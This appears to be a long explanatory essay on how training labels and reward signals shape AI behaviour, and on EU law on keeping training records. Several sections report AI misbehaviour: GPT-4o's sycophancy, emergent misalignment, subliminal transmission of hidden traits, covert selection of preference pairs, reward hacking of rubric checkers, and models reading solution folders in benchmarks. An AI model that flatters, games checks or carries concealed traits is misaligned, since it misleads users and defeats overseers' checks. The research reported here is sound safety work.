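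The program's rules were explicit, so anyone with access could read them. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Staff had noticed some of these rules in an earlier internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

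Joe Collier, a doctor at the school, recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that he improvised an experiment in November 1986. He asked an administrator who was entering applications to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the administrator changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the first version would have got an interview and the second would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the Commission reported.

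Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, alerted the Commission, which published its report in February 1988. A few days later, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988)).

Collier's test established what the program did, but not where it had learned to do it. Lowry and Macpherson write that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. Franglen's account of how he derived the rules supports them. The correlation between the program and the selectors is weaker support. Lowry and Macpherson estimate that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year, or 3%, may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race alone. Even if the program and the selectors agreed on 95 applicants in every 100, they would have disagreed on about 100 a year, who could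 have included all 60. To establish whether the bias came from the selectors, someone would have had to check how they had treated similar applicants of different sex and race.

Comparing medical schools' admissions figures would not have exposed the problem either, because 12% of students at St George's had non-European surnames, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

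On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

According to OpenAI's records, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of earlier chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Clicks can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory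 make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The withdrawal of the update was the closest thing to an experiment. The earlier version of the model gave more balanced answers, so the cause was somewhere in the update. But going back to that version undid every change at once. OpenAI's post doesn't describe retraining the model without the clicks while keeping everything else, which would have isolated their effect.

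Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

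The A/B tests had an obvious weakness, because OpenAI says it judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward signal used the same kind of click. If users reward flattery, more flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on their clicks. A summary of the clicks might have revealed a preference for agreement beforehand, but it could not have shown how much the new signal would weaken the other reward signals. That depends on the weights OpenAI gave the signals in training.

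### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a stranger habit, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", usually in odd metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this use rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and that the use of "gremlin" rose by 52%.

The first clue came from the operating logs, where answers written with "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT, made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. These answers had about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest. The instructions for that personality included using playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why the mentions were becoming more common with each new model.

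OpenAI then used the training record to compare how each reward signal had scored rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins and rollouts for the same task that did not. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets examined. During training, mentions had also risen in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers with them, although the reward applied only to answers with the instructions.

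OpenAI suggests that the habit then grew through a feedback loop, in which rewarded answers mentioned creatures, some of those answers became examples for supervised training, and the next model mentioned creatures more readily. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, as well as unusually many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This is a good case built almost entirely from records. Mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the model still had the training behind it. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, which fits the theory of a feedback loop. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but its post doesn't compare models trained with and without these changes, or specify whether human labels were behind the Nerdy reward.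 The same method would work whether or not a reward came from human labels, if the developer had kept the rollouts and their scores.

### Bad code and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment affects answers on subjects that the data never mention, unlike the goblins, which a word search of the data could find. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training.

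An auditor who summarised the 6,000 examples would correctly report that they taught the model to write insecure code. Predicting the rest of the model's behaviour would require knowing how it generalises, which the examples don't show. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a class. These models did not become misaligned in the same way. A count of security flaws would be identical for the two data sets, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intention the answers seem to imply.

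Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Most of the examples in these studies came from language models. One study used incorrect answers written by people, and its models also became broadly misaligned, but many of their answers were incoherent. So it is less certain how often ordinary human mistakes would have this effect.

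### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, even a careful reader would see nothing wrong with the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything in the wrong format and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had no comparable effect.

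Student models also picked up more worrying traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The researchers also had the teacher write out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and kept only correct solutions that another model had judged harmless. A student trained on these still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Neither people nor language models could reliably find traces of the traits in the filtered data.

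The effect depends on the student resembling the teacher. It generally failed between different models, but worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically for two networks that start with identical parameters. If one takes a small training step towards some goal, and the other then takes a small step towards imitating its outputs on any data, the second network's parameters will almost always move towards that goal and will not move against it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general finding, though some effects differed in size.

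Better attribution would not fully solve the problem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even if investigators correctly traced a behaviour to such data, they still would not know how the two were related.

Preference labels can pass a trait to a student model even when the student writes all the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model picked the sequences that became most and least probable when the judge was told to love a certain animal. Training the student on these pairs increased its preference for the animal, and training with the labels reversed reduced it. The effect varied between the three animals tested and was weakest for pandas.

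Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to reinforcement learning, where a judge with a favourite animal scored the student's own answers. They tried 48 combinations of models, animals and kinds of text, and excluded two that failed a preliminary check. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preferences moved towards the judge's by a statistically reliable amount. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourites. The shifts were small, and in several of the 17 combinations the animal the student actually named hardly changed.

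Human labellers probably couldn't pass on traits in this way. Cloud and colleagues' proof applies to networks that start from the same parameters, and the judges in both labelling experiments scored text by the probability they assigned to it, which a person can't do. The risk is greater when models write the labels or the answers, including when a contractor secretly copies labels from a chatbot.

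Even sound human labels could teach a model something hidden, depending on which ones a developer selects for training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. A model rates each comparison by how much a secret instruction, such as one to flatter the user, would increase the model's preference for the winning answer. The developer keeps the comparisons with the highest ratings. These appear unrelated to the instruction, yet training on them with direct preference optimisation produces the behaviour, even in a different model. The paper's own tests used 25,000 pairs selected this way from 740,000, and a method called SALVE searched for a written prompt that would describe what the pairs taught.

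This works without altering any label, so every entry could pass a hash check and a second labeller's review. To detect it, an auditor would also need the 715,000 rejected pairs and the developer's rule for selecting pairs.

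## What the law requires to be recorded and what records are worth in a dispute

Rejected pairs, or any other part of a training record, can help an outside investigator only if the developer kept them and has to hand them over. In the European Union, the AI Act sets most of the record-keeping rules. Data protection law and product liability law give people further ways to ask for those records.

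The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and managing workers (Annex III).

The record-keeping duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the expenses firm starts using its program now and never redesigns it, the duties may never apply. It is unclear whether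 retraining the same model on new labels would count as a design change.

The expenses program may not be high-risk. Annex III covers "decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships", a phrase that the European Commission's *Employment* page repeats. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says that the Commission's draft guidelines read the employment category broadly. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test is whether a system materially influences the decision, even if a manager formally makes it. The expenses program meets that test because it refuses claims by itself. But the firm using it could reply that refusing a claim applies the terms of employment without affecting them, or that checking receipts is a narrow procedural task, which can be exempt. The rest of this discussion assumes that the program is high-risk.

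### Labelling procedures and the labels themselves

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out how developers must manage training data, including its annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Developers must also consider what the data are supposed to measure. The expenses firm would therefore have to decide whether its labels represent the finance director's policy or the labellers' own view of reasonable spending.

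Article 11 requires technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must cover, including the origin and selection of the training data, the labelling procedures and what the system is designed to optimise for. The firm could meet the labelling requirement by writing that finance staff marked past approvals as right or wrong under version 3 of the instructions. The list does not require the firm to include L-07's mark on claim 88-0417 or L-12's disagreement with it. It requires dates and signatures on test reports but not on labels. Smaller companies may give all this information in a simplified form, under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

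The requirement to describe how data were selected could reveal more. A developer that picked preference pairs to suit a secret instruction would have to disclose its selection rule or write a misleading description.

Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it into service, must keep the required documentation for ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* includes the technical and quality management documentation in this requirement, but not the training data. Quality management has to include procedures for labelling and data retention, so the ten-year file would show how long the provider meant to keep its labels, which could be much less than ten years.

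Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically in an operating log. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out the purposes of this log, which include identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The Act gives little guidance on what to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* suggests giving each data set and training run a unique identifier. The law does not require these identifiers, but they would let an auditor work back from a logged decision to the data behind the model. Logs must be kept for at least six months, so if an employee complained after eight months, the firm might still have a description of its labelling but no record of the refusal.

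China regulates the labelling work more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers who use human labelling to write clear and workable labelling rules, train their labellers, and check a sample of the labels for accuracy. During an inspection, providers must explain their labelling rules and the source, scale and type of their training data. Inspectors can therefore ask whether a company checked its labels as well as how it produced them. But the Measures cover only generative services offered to the public, so they don't cover a non-generative internal program that approves or refuses expenses.

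### The refused claim for 620

The employee whose claim for 620 was refused has several ways to seek an answer, and few of them lead to the strict labeller.

| Route | What it can produce | Could it reach L-07's forty labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection request to the firm | How the program used the employee's data, and a copy of those data | Only labels on the employee's own past claims, and even that is arguable |
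| Article 86 of the AI Act | The program's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not |
| Complaint to the authority that enforces the AI Act | An official investigation | Yes, but the authority would see them, not necessarily the employee |
| Product liability claim | Relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds | Yes in principle, but the law does not cover a purely financial loss |
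| Suing the firm for the 620 | Whatever national rules on evidence allow | Only if the court considers them relevant |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as too low.

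The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

The firm could give an explanation of this kind without opening its training record. It could tell the employee that the program refuses claims over 500 and would have approved the same claim for 480. This would be true and useful, but the employee would not learn why the program treats large claims that way. The employee would also have to show that losing 620 was significant enough for the rule to apply.

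An older case, *Nowak* (2017), might apply to a few labels. The Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. If the firm trained its program on the employee's own earlier claims, the marks on those claims seem similar to an examiner's comments, and the employee could ask for a copy. The employee still could not get L-07's marks on colleagues' claims.

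The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, set out in Article 86. A person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Even so, a firm could probably describe the main elements of a refusal without mentioning who labelled the training data.

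The employee would also probably have a weak case if they relied on Article 86 in December 2026. The postponement did not name Article 86, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers their operators' duties under the whole Act.

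Official investigators have much stronger powers. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* notes. The authority can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data where its task requires it. An equality body that suspected discrimination could obtain documents through the authority. If they were not enough, it could ask the authority to arrange tests of the system, like the one Joe Collier improvised at St George's.

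If the firm had bought an expenses assistant that a company built on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office would normally supervise that company. The AI Office can enter premises, copy data and order a company to retain everything needed for an investigation. A retention order can protect only the labels that the company has not already deleted.

### When an AI product injures someone

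The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the employee's 620.

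Suppose instead that someone buys a skin-checking app in January 2027. The app classifies their melanoma as harmless, so their treatment starts late. The developer had trained the app on photographs that dermatologists labelled.

Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the labels on similar melanomas and the instructions the dermatologists followed. The court can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable way. According to the directive's introductory recitals, the evidence can include new documents that a defendant compiles from what it already has, so a court might ask for a list of every label that one dermatologist gave.

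The court must presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the claimant shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

In technically complex cases, a claimant can also have a defect or a causal link presumed by showing that it is likely, if proving it would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a good training record may be its best evidence. For example, the record could show that several dermatologists had checked every label on melanomas of that type.

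A breach of the AI Act's rules on training data might trigger the second presumption, but those rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Someone harmed by an app sold in January 2027 would have to rely on existing rules for medical devices. Even once the AI Act's rules apply, lawyers could dispute whether poor documentation of labelling breaks a rule meant to prevent missed cancers.

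The directive also gives developers mixed incentives to keep labels. They have to disclose only what they have, so a developer that deleted its labels may have nothing to withhold, and the first presumption may not apply. But it would have less evidence to show a court inclined to presume a defect because the case was so complex. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

### Should documented human guidance earn lighter scrutiny?

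Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation of AI favours human guidance in training, provided that developers document it. Under this approach, a regulator requires each company to identify its own risks, adopt measures against them and check that the measures work, but leaves the choice of technique to the company. Governments already regulate aviation, chemical plants and food safety this way. The approach suits fields where the sources of danger vary and results are hard to measure, and Coglianese and Crum think AI is one of them.

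A company under such rules has to show that people paid attention to the risks. Some argue that if its system will make decisions without human involvement, that attention has to come during training. They suggest that a company with robust records of human guidance might earn waivers or less scrutiny of the model itself, and compare this to the fast-track approval of promising drugs in the United States.

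The final AI Act supports only part of this argument. Article 14 mainly requires human oversight of a system in use, whereas Coglianese and Crum, writing when the Act was still a draft, read its requirement for human oversight "built" into a system as an invitation to guide training. Article 10 and Annex IV do cover labelling, but they give no preference to human labels over a model's. Coglianese and Crum also relied on a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

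Lighter scrutiny in return for good paperwork is the riskiest part of the proposal. For most Annex III systems, including those used in employment, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside check. The firm's file could accurately describe a careful procedure with two labellers and a reviewer even if the labels included forty mistakes. A company whose contractors secretly copied their labels from a chatbot would report in good faith that experts had written them. An inspector who read only the description would miss both problems. Re-marking a sample of cases could expose the mistakes, though perhaps not the copying. Documentation of human guidance therefore seems a better reason to inspect the labels than to relax scrutiny of the model.

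Even an accurate explanation may not settle who is responsible. Suppose leave-out retraining showed that L-07's forty labels caused the refusal. L-07 was following instructions that the finance director had approved, and a manager had decided to let the program refuse claims without review. Retraining cannot establish which of them is responsible for the refusal.

The employee may not need to know how the firm's program learned to refuse the hotel bill, because the firm owes the 620 if its expenses policy covers the bill. The labels would matter more if an outside company had supplied them and the firm wanted that company to bear the loss. The outcome could then depend on a record that distinguished the labeller's errors from the firm's instructions.

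### Trade secrets and explanations after harm

Companies often resist disclosure by claiming that their data and methods are trade secrets. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see. The Product Liability Directive also lets courts order disclosure under conditions that protect confidentiality. In both cases, the claimant may have to rely on an expert or a judge who has seen material withheld from the claimant.

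American courts have differed on whether the workings of software used against a defendant can be kept secret from the defence. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a prison sentence although the judge had seen a risk score from a program whose maker kept its method secret. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of a DNA-matching program to let the defence examine its source code under a protective order.

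Grozdanovski (2024) uses both cases in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* to argue that people in such disputes need more than proof of whether a company followed the rules. In a fair trial, both sides must be able to understand and contest the evidence. In a dispute about harm from an AI system, they therefore need to know how the system works and why it produced the harmful result. Grozdanovski examined two draft EU directives on liability and found that their rules on evidence mainly helped courts judge compliance with standards such as those in the AI Act. A company could meet every standard and still be unable to explain why its system caused harm.

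Since then, the European Commission has withdrawn one of the drafts, the AI Liability Directive, and the other has become the Product Liability Directive. Its disclosure rule covers any relevant evidence, which could include labels and saved models as well as compliance documents. But its presumptions allow the claimant in the melanoma case to win without anyone discovering why the app was wrong. This helps an injured person who could not have afforded the investigation, but it does not provide the explanation Grozdanovski wants.

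To provide it, an expert might have to retrain the app without the disputed labels. That would require the labels and the other details of the training run. A developer could keep every document on the AI Act's ten-year list and still be unable to supply them.

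## What is gained and lost when a system learns without human labels

In autonomous learning, a system may receive millions of rewards without a person judging any of its decisions, so the developer has no human labels to keep or disclose to investigators. But a scoring program can reproduce its results exactly, which people often can't, and the developer can store every attempt with its score.

### Self-play and AlphaGo Zero

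Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to DeepMind (2017), early versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

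In each position, a neural network gives every move a probability and predicts who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on promising moves. This search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone, so the search's results become the network's training targets. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% but 800 of the 1,600 simulations began with it, the target for that move would be 50% in the first 30 moves of a game.

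When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the result becomes the target for the network's forecasts. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for one position is:

loss = (result − forecast)² − sum over all moves of (search share × log of the network's probability)

The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part is the cross-entropy loss from the expense-claims example, except that a search, rather than a labeller, supplies the target. As the network improves, the search improves too and provides better targets.

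After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The two programs also had different networks and search methods, so the score can't be credited to self-play alone. To compare more fairly, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and became a much stronger player.

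A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same learning algorithm and network design, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed features. The result suggests that this human material made Master weaker, though it doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the hand-designed features.

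People still made some decisions for AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. They chose a scoring system suited to computers because the usual ones aren't well defined when a game stops early. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

Go suits self-play because its rules define winning, and expense claims have no such rules. The firm could set a program that submits claims against one that reviews them, but someone would have to decide what counts as a win. If the reviewer won by saving money, its best strategy would be to refuse every claim.

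### Automatic checkers and DeepSeek-R1

An automatic checker tests an answer against a fixed standard. A unit test runs code and compares its output with the expected output. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. People still use their judgement to choose the tests and to write the statement to be proved. If someone translates a theorem into formal language incorrectly, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

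In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used automatic checkers to train a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but neither was based on the quality of the reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared their rewards:

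advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose four of a model's 16 answers to a question are right and earn 1, while the other twelve are wrong and earn 0, counting only the reward for correctness. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

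R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, Guo and colleagues asked people to rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using these as examples, and people checked the results. The team first trained R1 on thousands of these rewritten examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on further examples.

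| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad problems | Following instructions | General answers, judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, automatic rewards only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after about 800,000 further examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
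| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The final R1 was far better at following instructions and slightly better on AIME, but it never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad problems. That shortfall fits Guo and colleagues' earlier suspicion that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model discovers. The evidence is weak, because R1 also had less than half of R1-Zero's computing time and an extra reward for sticking to one language.

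Even R1-Zero depended heavily on people. The model it started from had learned from web pages and e-books, which contained much human reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models. The mathematics problems came with reference answers. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. A proof checker removes this difficulty only if the model writes its proof in formal language.

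Developers have since adopted this kind of training widely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits rewards from programs that check a model's output with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. R1-Zero's scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Written principles and a model as judge

When no program can check an answer, a developer can describe what a good one looks like and have a language model judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used about ten principles to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. They started with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model suggested an app. The researchers then had the model criticise and rewrite its answer. The new answer advised against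 the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers trained the original model on such rewritten answers.

Next, the trained model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. A preference model was trained on these choices together with human labels. People had judged which answers were more helpful, and only the AI judged which were less harmful. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as it does with human feedback.

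Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found this one less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. However, the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people who labelled the earlier training data had rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in what the researchers wanted, which new human labels could also have taught.

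Labels can help explain a system's behaviour. Bai and colleagues traced their assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Even so, they argue that large collections of labels reveal little about what developers are training for, because nobody can "understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI can summarise many of the preferences in a set of labels, although both leave a substantial part unexplained.

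A list of principles is easier to read than 100,000 labels, but a judge model still has to interpret it. If the expenses firm writes "approve reasonable spending", what the judge model rates as a reasonable hotel bill will affect training as much as the principle does. An investigator would need to know which principle applied to each comparison, which version of the judge model made the choice and how strongly it preferred the winner.

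In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, keeping firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters. Its Claude models use the document to write training conversations and answers, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and argues that publishing it helps people tell intended from unintended behaviour. This is useful to an investigator, but if Claude does something the document forbids, the investigator can't tell from the document which part of training went wrong.

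### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system earns a higher reward without getting better at what its developers wanted, and it may even get worse. This can also happen with human labels. For example, models have learned to make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. With automatic signals, a system gets many more attempts to find a weakness, and it doesn't have to fool a person.

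Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the problem grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a checking model decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. If criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 applied and the checking model credited the first two, the reward would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

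Training used either a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three still stronger models marked the same answers by the same rubrics. The table covers only criteria that the checker had not credited 25 steps earlier, and shows how much of the credit for them was false, meaning that all three models rejected it.

| Subject | False share of new credit, weak checker | False share of new credit, stronger checker |
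|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because as real improvements run out, false credit makes up a larger share of new credit even if its amount stays the same. But the medical model trained with the weak checker also got worse on a separate test, HealthBench, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger checker kept improving.

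The most common error was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. For example, if a criterion for a travel question required both the spending limit and the exception for conferences, a checker might accept an answer that gave only the limit. Both checkers made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

A better checker didn't solve every problem. The three capable models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred those from before training when they judged each answer as a whole without the rubrics. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics gave credit for completeness and largely left out the other qualities. All these verdicts came from AI judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat them as a stronger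 reference and not as the truth.

Finished models also take shortcuts. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave five models 89 programming and computing tasks, and left a folder containing the solutions and tests where the models could find it. A monitoring program recorded every time a model opened or changed one of these files. The researchers tried four warnings, and the table shows the results for two of them and for runs with no warning.

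| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The figures for runs without a warning are hard to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, so opening them may not have been cheating. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The second column is more worrying, because the models had a general instruction to avoid shortcuts. Even there, opening a file doesn't prove that a model copied from it, and the monitor missed any shortcut that didn't involve the folder, so the true rate of cheating could be higher or lower.

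Models also rank differently on different tests. Of the four that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 opened the folder most often but was the least likely to cheat on ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests means breaking the specification. Roth and colleagues also can't show that automatic rewards taught the models to take shortcuts, because they examined only the finished models, which developers train on a mixture of human and automatic signals.

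### Cost, speed and the limits of human ability

By a rough estimate, training R1-Zero cost under four cents per automatically judged answer, including writing the answer, checking it and learning from it. Training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, and Guo and colleagues put the total cost at $202,000, assuming that each GPU rents for $2 an hour. The estimate excludes the model's earlier training, the staff, the experiments and the collection of questions with known answers.

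At Lambert's 2026 estimate of at least a dollar per human judgement, having people judge all those answers would cost more than $5.3 million. Developers would instead collect a smaller set of labels and train a reward model on them. A set of 33,000 prompts, the size of InstructGPT's, would cost $33,000 at one dollar per prompt and $330,000 at ten. Human labels can therefore cost about as much in total as R1-Zero's training, even though each judgement costs far more.

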